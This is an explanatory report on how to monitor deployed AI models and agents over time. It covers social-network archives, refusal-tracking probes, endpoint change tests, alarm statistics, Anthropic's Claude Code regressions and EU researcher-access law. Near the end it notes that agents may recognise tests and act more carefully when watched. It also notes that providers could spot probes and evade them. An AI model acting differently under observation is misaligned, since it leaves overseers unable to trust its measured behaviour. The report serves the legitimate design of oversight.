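Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. Its agents post, comment and vote in public, so researchers can easily follow thousands of them without asking a company for logs. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that requests the 50 newest posts every two minutes. In 78 days it collected 2.6 million posts by 175,886 accounts. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) uses a later version of the archive, which extends to 6 May and contains 179,062 accounts. The number of new accounts had therefore fallen from more than 2,000 a day to about 140.

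The archive's coverage falls when activity rises. The program can collect at most 36,000 posts a day, which was enough for a typical day in March or April. Gautam and colleagues estimate that it caught fewer than 10% of posts on 9 February, when activity spiked. Coverage of comments is much less complete. The archive had 1.2 million comments by mid-April, but Moltbook had already reported 14.3 million by 29 March, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). Studies that use the archive to examine who replies to whom therefore rely on a non-random sample of less than a tenth of the comments.

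Many accounts would make poor panel members, since 28.5% of those in the archive posted exactly once. The number of registered agents is even less informative. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage claim of more than 2.8 million registered agents, about 16 times the number with posts in the archive.

A more basic difficulty is that people can post too. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million claimed agents, and journalists who found that a person could post as any agent. Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell human activity from agent activity. Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A ratio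 below 0.5 means the account posts regularly, which suggests an agent working alone, while a ratio above 1 suggests that a person was prompting it. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. The other accounts, about 46,000, had too few posts to classify.

Li's main evidence for the method is a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterward, against 36.9% overall. This shows that irregular accounts had attentive owners, but not that the owners wrote or prompted the posts. Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, had no significant relationship with timing. Li concludes that these signs and timing capture different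 kinds of influence, but the result could equally mean that timing is a weak test.

The shutdown could also distort the measure. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, but the shutdown stretched one of its 20 intervals to 44 hours, it would score about 1.45 and look human-influenced. Any such calculation has to exclude that gap.

Daily rhythms don't establish whether people are prompting the agents either, since an agent on a laptop that its owner switches off at night would have one even if nobody ever prompted it. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found clear daily patterns in the first nine days of posts and attributed them to the owners' time zones. Gautam and colleagues, with 78 days of data from the same archive, considered activity nearly uniform and took this as a sign of automation, although the busiest hour had about 55% more posts than the quietest.

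Moltbook's own checks were no more reliable. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that people got past them to run spam campaigns. The checks also caught the wrong account at least once. Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0, an account followed in *Autoreflection* (2026), for failing a test designed to prove that it was an AI, even though it posted 6,224 comments in 11 days, some of them long and only milliseconds apart.

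Gautam and colleagues treat every author as an autonomous agent, so they sought no ethics approval for research on human subjects. That reasoning is doubtful if people wrote or dictated many of the posts. The researchers do acknowledge that owners may not have expected anyone to archive their agents' output.

The accounts that Li classified as autonomous were also hard to track, since 75.4% of those active early on never reappeared in the longer observation period. Inattentive owners may not have noticed that their agents needed reconnecting. A panel that began before the shutdown would have lost many of its most autonomous members for a reason unrelated to their behavior.

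### Asking the firms that deploy agents

Most company agents never post in public, so researchers have to ask their owners about them. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and, between July and October 2025, surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in production or a pilot phase. The researchers reached respondents through conferences, online courses, LinkedIn, Discord and X, and they acknowledge that the sample probably leans towards their own professional networks.

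This survey was a reasonable way to learn how engineers build agents, but repeating it the same way would not produce a trend, because a different conference or a more popular Discord post could bring in different firms. All 47 questions were optional, and only 53 of the 86 respondents answered the one about response times. Of those, 66% said their system could take minutes or longer to respond. Even if two rounds were both random samples of 53, that figure would have to change by about 18 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If 75% of the systems were in both rounds, and their answers had a correlation of 0.8 between rounds, a change of about 11 points would be enough. Detecting a 5-point change would take roughly 690 systems per round with fresh samples, or 280 with such a panel.

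A repeated survey would first need a list of firms to draw from. It should follow the deployed system instead of the person who answered, because engineers change jobs and two colleagues may describe the same agent. That requires a confidential identifier for each system, which an anonymous form cannot provide. A short set of questions should stay the same in every round. All the answers should refer to one date, because a firm could change its model during a collection period as long as the three months Pan and colleagues used.

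The survey should also go back to firms whose agents have disappeared. Pan and colleagues included only systems in production or a pilot because they aimed to describe agents that had survived so far. In a repeated survey, the same filter would drop every failure and make agents seem to improve. It would help to ask firms whether the system is still running and, if not, why they stopped it.

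## Repeated questioning: detecting when deployed systems change

A panel records whatever its members ask of their agents, so a change in the record could come from the agents or from the requests. Researchers can rule out the requests as the cause by using probes, which are fixed questions or tasks that they give to a system in every round to see whether its responses change. Probes require only an account and money to pay for the answers, not a list of users or access to anyone's logs. Most existing projects probe language models, which are simpler to question than the agents built on them.

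### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that tracks how often language models refuse to repeat Wikipedia text about social issues. It uses fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages, so later edits cannot alter the test. The pages were matched to 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 added topics that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Each prompt is "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal probably has more to do with the subject than with the wording.

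OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek receive the pages every two weeks, DeepSeek in both English and Chinese. Each round takes about ten days, so weekly rounds would be difficult. Only OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter for harmful text, receives the pages weekly. A program counts an answer as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

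GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, but about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese topics. The system recorded two sudden shifts in 2025. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no such rise for GPT-5 or the filter. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. Texas legislators were then passing a bill to let private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. OpenAI had announced no policy change, and Dai and colleagues stress that they can only speculate about the causes, which might include chance or an unrelated update.

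These percentages are based on very few pages. The 20% for abortion was two pages out of ten, and the rise for Israel was at most four pages. The system also sends each page only once per round. To check the abortion result, the researchers sent each of four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times.

| Page | Routine round | Open refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | refused | 100 |
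| Abortion | refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (for comparison) | not refused | 0 |

The third page shows that a single answer can mislead. A page with a 75% chance of refusal will get different results in two successive rounds 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even if the model never changes. The second page is better evidence of a real shift. If GPT-4.1 had always refused it 88% of the time, the chance of three earlier rounds without an open refusal would have been only 0.2% (0.12³). Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion pages probably did increase. The evidence on Israel is weaker because they report no such recheck for those pages.

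The measuring method also changed during the study. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for 103 of its 166 refusals in the first round, so from 15 August the researchers shortened such pages and tried again. Any fall in its refusals around that date could be due to the shorter text. The list of refusal phrases could cause a similar problem, because the researchers compiled it from each model's first round. A model's refusals would seem to fall if it began to refuse in new words, or if it began quietly substituting other text instead of refusing openly. DeepSeek made such a substitution when it replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position.

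### Dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that four properties of language models make one-off audits inadequate. Metaxa also co-created AI Watchman.

- Models are dynamic: their answers vary at random, and companies change models and instructions without always announcing it.
- Their output is ephemeral: nobody can find out later how a model would have answered a question that nobody asked at the time.
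- They are embedded in other software, such as filters and search tools, which affects what the user sees.
- They are increasingly personalised, because many chatbots now remember facts about their users.

The second property is the best reason to start early. A researcher can sometimes recover old data from a company's logs, but the answers to unasked questions are gone once the company retires the model. (Models whose weights are public are an exception, since anyone can run an old copy.)

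AI Watchman deals with the first two properties better than the last two. It questions models through their APIs, with no user history, and it approximates ChatGPT by combining the filter's results with those of OpenAI's best available model. An observatory could cover personalisation with test accounts that have invented histories, such as those of a retired teacher or a young programmer. It would need to restore each account's memory before every round, because the probes would otherwise become part of the history.

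Randomness is the most expensive of these problems to address. Metaxa and Engler recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Dai and colleagues estimate that running every model weekly would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year with one answer per page, so 15 to 25 answers per page would cost roughly $170,000 to $360,000 a year. A cheaper design would send every page 20 times at the start, for about $4,300 to $5,500, and once per round after that. Pages with a new result would then be repeated another 20 times, as would a random sample of the others, to catch changes that a single answer missed.

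### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to changes in deployed models with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and some results seemed to confirm it. For example, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%.

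The programs had improved, however. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the output unusable for a system that expected only code. In the revised paper, the researchers removed the extra text and found that GPT-4's success rate had risen from 52% to 70%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on the paper's first version, Narayanan and Kapoor had objected that the paper never checked whether the code was correct. They distinguished a model's capability from its behaviour, which developers can easily change through further training. Both matter to an observatory, because a change in behaviour like the one in June can break a developer's software even when the model can still program.

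In their commentary, Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised a test that asked whether numbers were prime, because every number in the first version was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both were equally bad. The revised paper used equal numbers of primes and composites and still found a drop in accuracy, from 84% to 51%. The two results are compatible because the composites were different. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, but about 95% of composites in the range have one, and a model that works step by step can often find it. The March version usually worked step by step, whereas the June version just answered.

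Every probe needs a baseline for how much its answers vary without any update. Chen and colleagues also measured this for an opinion survey. When they gave the survey twice to the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27% differed, far more than chance would explain.

### Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

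OpenAI had labelled the two models in the 2023 study as different versions. Unannounced changes are harder to detect. Customers send requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves a model, but cannot see what runs behind it. The provider might substitute a compressed model to save money, or a fault might send some requests to the wrong server.

Researchers usually compare a sample of the endpoint's current output with one from an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models produced different output from the weights Meta had released. *You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of the text and also tests mixtures of output from two models, since a change may affect only some answers. For example, a fault at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests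 to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak and went undetected for weeks.

Comparing whole answers is expensive, so newer tests use a single token, which is a word or part of one. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and some endpoints report the highest of these. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour and recorded the reported probabilities. These fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. They flagged a change only when the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

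Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, report the probabilities it needs.

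*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally starts its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, and the answer can start with either. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The researchers found such prompts by trying many random ones three times each and keeping those that gave more than one answer. They then recorded 50 answers to each of up to five prompts, and asked for three new answers to each prompt every day.

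Three answers to one prompt are too few to show that a system has changed. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), which would make it look as if one token had become more likely. Each prompt's three answers would agree by chance on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 rounds. The researchers also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI that it had replaced one Mistral model with another.

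Neither method shows what changed or whether the new version is better or worse. The 2025 method can detect a single step of further training, which few users would notice, and new hardware could also trigger either method. They are best used as cheap alarms that prompt a closer look. A provider could also recognise the probes and keep serving the old model to whoever sends them, and an hourly prompt of "x" would be easy to spot. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic.

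### A running total that raises an alarm

Once an observatory has a series of measurements, it needs a rule for deciding when a change is large enough to investigate. The simplest rule raises an alarm if one result is far from normal. It catches sudden large changes but often misses small lasting ones, because it ignores earlier rounds. The cumulative-sum method adds up the evidence:

$$S(t) = \max\bigl(0,\; S(t-1) + z(t) - k\bigr)$$

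Here *z(t)* is the number of standard deviations by which round *t* exceeds the normal level. The allowance *k* makes the total, *S*, drift back towards zero when nothing has changed, and *S* can't fall below zero. An alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a limit *h*.

Suppose an observatory sends a prompt 100 times a week, and the model normally refuses 20 times, with a standard deviation of 4. The table uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

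| Week | Refusals | *z* | *z* − *k* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 27 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 24 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

No single week is more than two standard deviations above normal, but the total passes 5 in week 8. The method also gives a rough date for the change. According to *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), the best guess is the round after the total was last zero, which here is week 3.

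A higher *h* means fewer false alarms but slower detection of real changes. The next table shows the average number of rounds before an alarm, using figures from SAS, a statistical software company.

| True refusals per 100 | Shift in standard deviations | Rounds to alarm, *h* = 5 | Rounds to alarm, *h* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (false alarm) | 931 | 2,553 |
| 22 | 0.5 | 38 | 51 |
| 24 | 1 | 10.4 | 12.4 |
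| 28 | 2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

If the alarm required a single week above 32 refusals (three standard deviations above the baseline), detecting a rise to 24 a week would take about 44 weeks. The cumulative sum takes about 10. More repeats would also shorten the delay. With 400 prompts a week, the same rise in the refusal rate would be two standard deviations, and the cumulative sum would detect it in about four weeks.

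These figures are for a total that detects only rises. Most people running an observatory would also want to detect falls, which requires a second total. With both totals and *h* = 5, a stable series gives a false alarm about every 465 rounds. That is nearly nine years for one weekly series, but 500 weekly series would produce about one false alarm a week, or one a fortnight if each used only the total for rises.

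### Seasonal baselines and many series

The figures above assume that the normal level is constant and that rounds are independent. Often neither is true. In an example from Bourazas, a chart designed to produce a false alarm every 200 rounds produces one every 38 if successive results have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each result from the previous ones and apply the cumulative sum to the prediction errors.

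Outbreak detection adjusts for seasonal variation in a similar way. Analysts estimate the expected number of cases for a given week from the same few weeks of earlier years, and give past outbreaks less weight so that they don't raise the threshold. Suppose users normally interrupt agents on 9% of turns in March and 6% in late December, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. A late-December figure of 8.4% would look unremarkable next to March's, but it is three standard deviations above the late-December norm.

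Few AI products have existed in the same form long enough to provide several years of data, so daily and weekly cycles are easier to estimate than longer ones. These shorter cycles may matter even for fixed probes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest that some providers might switch to lighter models at busy times. AI Watchman questions DeepSeek only between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, when prices are lower, so it would miss any such switch outside those hours.

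An observatory with hundreds of series also has to limit false alarms. Raising *h* to 6 would reduce them to about one every two and a half weeks across 500 series, each monitored for both increases and decreases, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation would then take two more rounds on average.

Another approach, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of alarms that are false. For each series, the observatory calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing had changed, and ranks the 500 values from smallest to largest. To keep the expected share of false alarms to 10%, it finds the last value in the ranking that is no larger than its rank × 0.1 ÷ 500, and flags every series up to that point. The limit is 0.0002 for the first value and 0.002 for the tenth. The procedure detects more real changes than a rule designed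 to avoid every false alarm.

AI Watchman displays 52 categories for each of five systems, or 260 series. Anyone who searches that many series for a dramatic jump will probably find one, even if no company has changed anything. The recheck of the abortion pages was valuable because it used new answers. The answers that set off an alarm can't confirm it, since the researchers chose them for being extreme. Observatory operators should also expect alarms to come in groups, because one model update can move dozens of series at once.

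### Three changes to Claude Code

On 14 April 2026, Nolan's *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* reported complaints that Claude had become less reliable. About nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

| In effect in 2026 | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Shorter waits, but users found Claude less intelligent |
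| 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | A new instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, with an exception for demanding tasks | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic reports that the API was unaffected. A test comparing the API's output before and after 4 March should therefore have found no change, even though many users of Claude Code were getting worse results. An observatory has to test the product that people use as well as the model inside it.

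The complaints were a poor indicator of when the changes were in effect. None of the three changes was in effect in the latest version of Claude Code between 10 and 16 April, yet Nolan's article appeared in the middle of that period. Some users may not have updated, and others were presumably describing earlier problems. Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback.

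Its own tests also missed the problems at first. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so outsiders testing the public product would have needed a task with a pause that long to trigger it. A separate change to how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public versions. The third change lasted only four days, so a weekly probe would have had a 57% chance of running while it was in effect, and a fortnightly probe 29%.

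This is the company's account, and it gives few figures. Outsiders could have checked its claim about the API with the tests described above if they had started running them before March.

### Which comparison isolates which cause

Drift can come from changes in the model, the surrounding software and instructions, the users and their tasks, or the environment in which the agent works. Testing for any one of these requires a comparison that holds the other three constant.

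| Source of drift | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Model | The same prompts sent directly to the API on two dates, using the observatory's own unchanged software |
| Software and instructions | The same model and tasks in the old and new versions of the product |
| Users and tasks | Records of real use compared with fixed probes over the same period |
| Environment | The same agent in a frozen copy of its environment and in the live one |

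For the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic first ruled out the API and then examined the product. It removed lines from the system prompt (the product's standing instructions) one at a time to measure what each contributed. This method was particularly useful for the third change, a new instruction introduced on 16 April, the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing Claude Code before and after that date would have mixed their effects. Anthropic tested the instruction on both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 and found the same 3% drop, which points to the instruction rather than the new model as the cause.

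Outsiders can partly copy this approach, because Claude Code has numbered versions. Someone who saved an old version could run it alongside the new one with the same model. But some settings are stored on the company's servers, so an old version would pick up any change to those.

If results on fixed probes stay level while users interrupt their agents more often, the most likely explanation is a change in users or tasks. But the probes may omit the kind of work that got worse, as they would have with the idle sessions. If an observatory has records of the tasks, it can also recalculate the later figures using the earlier mix of tasks, as the first section did for a changing mix of products.

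Environmental drift matters more for agents than for chatbots. An agent that books flights may start to fail because an airline has redesigned its website. If the agent still succeeds on a saved copy of the old site, it is probably unchanged. Users still experience the failure, so an observatory should report results on both the live site and the saved copy.

### Giving agents the same tasks again

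The 2023 study included an early probe of an agent, in which Chen and colleagues connected GPT-4 to software that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several steps. Its answers matched the correct ones in 1.2% of cases in March and 37.8% in June. Greater knowledge does not explain the whole increase. In at least one case, the March version found the right answer, but the software rejected it because it was in the wrong format. Because formatting can determine whether an agent completes a task, a probe should record the agent's complete sequence of actions as well as the final score.

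A modern version might give a coding agent a copy of a software project, a simulated email account and a fixed date, and reset everything before each run. A program would check whether the agent repaired the fault and whether it deleted any files unnecessarily. The environment should have no connection to real websites, because a test could otherwise affect people outside it, as when one sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

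Long tasks magnify small changes. If an agent completes each of 50 steps correctly 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it will succeed in 61% of runs. If its reliability per step falls to 98.5%, it will succeed in only 47%. An observatory would need about 210 runs before the change and 210 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop. For the same chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 67%, it would need about 3,750 runs before and 3,750 after. That drop is roughly the size of the one Anthropic found, if its 3% means percentage points.

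Using the same tasks in every round would reduce these numbers, because differences in difficulty would largely cancel out, as differences between members do in a panel. Spreading the runs over many tasks also helps. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that asking five prompts ten times each detected changes better than asking one prompt 50 times. The same probably applies to agents, since an update may affect some kinds of work and not others.

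Even cheap monitoring can lack lasting funding. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that one project, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Agents cost more per test because each run may involve dozens of model calls. At a hypothetical $2 a run, 200 runs a week would cost about $21,000 a year for a single agent. Those runs would also reveal little about rare failures. If an agent wrongly deleted a file once in 10,000 runs, the failure would appear about once a year.

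Tasks can also become less useful as tests over time. A new model may have seen the solutions in its training data and remember the answer instead of working it out. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this by using programming problems whose solutions had been public only since December 2022. Tasks can also become too easy. Once an agent succeeds every time, its score can show a decline but not an improvement. Responses to an unchanged text can also depend on how recent a model's training data is. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat some passages about 2024 and 2025, saying it could not verify them. A model trained on later data might repeat them, so refusals would fall without any change in policy.

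An observatory can replace a fifth of its tasks every quarter, running the old and new tasks together for one round to preserve the trend. It should keep some tasks private, although the company that runs the agent will still receive them each time they are used.

The agent may recognise a test, as some models have before release, especially if it sees an obvious clue such as a simulated inbox with five neat emails. If it behaves more carefully when it detects a test, its probe results could improve while its behaviour in real use stays the same or gets worse. To check for this, researchers could run each task in two settings, one plainly artificial and one rebuilt from a session donated by a panel member, with personal details replaced. If the agent deleted files without permission more often in the realistic runs, the artificial probe would be making it look more careful than it is. The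 gap could also arise because realistic projects are messier, so researchers would have to match the difficulty of the two versions. A small gap would be less informative, because the agent might have recognised both settings as tests.

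## European researcher access: obtaining data that companies hold

Probes can reveal a change in a product, but most of what agents do for real customers is recorded only in companies' logs. Researchers who study social media have long had the same problem, and for years they relied on tools that platforms offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and journalists used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, accepts academics and non-profit researchers but excludes most journalists, and users do much of their analysis in an environment that Meta controls. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) also report in *If at first you don't succeed* that X charges high fees and that they found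 TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

Meta worked closely with outside academics on a series of experiments during the 2020 US election. Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics had the final say over the papers. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor and the project's independent observer, concluded in *Science* in 2023 that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy. But he did not consider the project a model for future research, because the academics were independent only because Meta allowed it.

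*Research opportunities and challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* cites the same project as an example of how undisclosed algorithm changes can bias results. If a company changes its usual news feed midway through an experiment comparing that feed with an alternative, the two halves of the experiment measure different things.

Metaxa and Engler conclude that researchers can't rely on technology companies to provide data, and that AI companies have much the same reasons to withhold it as social media companies did. The European Union has tried to solve this by legally requiring companies to give researchers access.

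### How Article 40 works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines in the EU. Article 40, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces in full, gives researchers two ways to get data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Paragraph 12 lets researchers ask a company directly for data that anyone can see on its service. Under paragraph 4, only "vetted researchers" can get internal data.

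To be vetted, researchers must belong to a research organisation such as a university, be independent of commercial interests, and disclose their funding. They must show that they can protect the data and that they need everything they request. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights, or assess what companies are doing about those risks. They must commit to making the results available to the public free of charge.

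Researchers apply to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. They may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. If that coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request that sets the method of access and its start and end dates.

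A company can object only if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. A company that objects must propose an alternative.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets detailed rules for this access. Its examples of data that researchers can request include what individual users saw, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that the catalogues omit. Companies must supply codebooks and changelogs, and they can't set their own deletion rules or restrict standard analytical tools unless the formal request specifies these limits. Commercial concerns can justify a more secure method of access but not an automatic refusal.

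The regulation also sets deadlines, which the table combines with those in Article 40.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, or longer if justified |
| Company asks for changes to the request | 15 days |
| Coordinator rules on the changes | 15 days |
| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days |
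| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

The coordinator can refuse mediation, and its own ruling stands if mediation fails. But if every step took the maximum time listed, about 33 weeks would pass before the company had to deliver any data. The three changes that caused complaints about Claude Code all began and ended within seven weeks. A researcher could still study them afterwards if the company had kept the logs, but Article 40 does not require companies to keep data for possible future requests.

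Article 40 also suits a single study better than an observatory. Vetted status covers one project, access ends on a fixed date, and comparing five companies would take five applications.

### The first requests

In a September 2025 survey by the Irish regulator, 103 researchers planned to make 602 requests for internal data in the first year, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. The application portal opened on 28 October. By 19 May 2026, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That was 8% of the planned number after more than half the year.

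An official told Brandstätter (2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*) that none of the applicants had obtained data by then. Regulators had still not approved a single application in mid-September, according to notes by Bruns (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*) on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*) had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews. AlgorithmWatch confirms in a press release that it requested the data, but if Weller was right, it had not yet received them.

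Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their own failed application. They applied on the first day for data on paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Nearly four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application because it failed five of the seven conditions. The researchers couldn't prove that they worked at universities because their documents were in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use. They now advise applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

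Their experience is weak evidence about later applicants' chances, since they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. But the preparation required favours large universities. *Research opportunities and challenges* also notes that researchers need data access to win grants but need funding to pursue access.

The rules on public data have been in force since 2023 and have led to more enforcement. In December 2025, the Commission fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists the obstacles as slow reviews, tight quotas and a ban on scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* adds that X can't use high prices to restrict this research, or exclude people because they don't belong to an institution or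 live outside the EU. The Commission has also accepted commitments from AliExpress, and DW reports preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok failed to give researchers adequate access to public data.

Approval rates still differ greatly between companies. In March 2026, Bruns reported that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Some researchers have gone to court. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access without quotas for research on the Hungarian election. Seeking access can take many months. In an earlier case, the group applied in April 2024 for data on Germany's next federal election, and X refused in November, according to *Big Tech Accused of Stonewalling European Social Media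 Researchers*. The group sued in February 2025, the month Germans voted.

### Whether the law covers AI agents

One AI assistant, ChatGPT, is now covered. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties will apply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the designation also covers the ordinary chat function, but they argue that this function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess.

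From January, vetted researchers should be able to ask OpenAI how ChatGPT selects and ranks its sources. They might also get records of an agent that searches the web to plan a trip, if they can connect it to a systemic risk. The designation doesn't appear to cover Codex sessions, calls to OpenAI's API or agents that a bank builds for itself. Assistants from companies whose services the Commission hasn't designated also appear to be excluded. The right to public data would add little, because conversations and agent logs are usually private. Companies must also report incidents, but they send those reports to regulators rather than researchers.

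The threshold also suits agents poorly because it is based on the number of users. A coding agent with 2 million European users who each generated 500 tool calls a day would make a billion calls daily but have less than a twentieth of the users needed for designation. An observatory for agents would therefore need either a new law, perhaps with a threshold based on activity, or an agreement that companies sign voluntarily.

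### The Sentinel system: sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a system called Sentinel to study records it doesn't hold. Insurers and health systems have data that could reveal a drug's rare side effects, but much of it is too sensitive to share. These "data partners" therefore keep their records and convert them into a common format, with the same tables and codes for prescriptions, diagnoses and so on. A coordinating centre writes a program, for example to count strokes among new users of two drugs, and sends it to every partner. The partners run it on their own computers and return summaries, which the centre combines.

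Agent developers could do the same with three shared tables, for deployments, sessions and tool calls. A query might count how many of each developer's sessions in October gave an agent permission to delete files, and in how many of those the user stopped the agent just after a deletion. Every developer would count both by the same rule, whereas the three published measures of how long coding agents run use different rules.

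Some questions, such as whether the task required a deletion, cannot be answered from any field. To answer these, developers could all run the same version of a classifier, and people could check a sample of its decisions at each company. If an agent used two developers' models in one session, both developers would count that session, and the centre could not detect the duplicate from the summaries.

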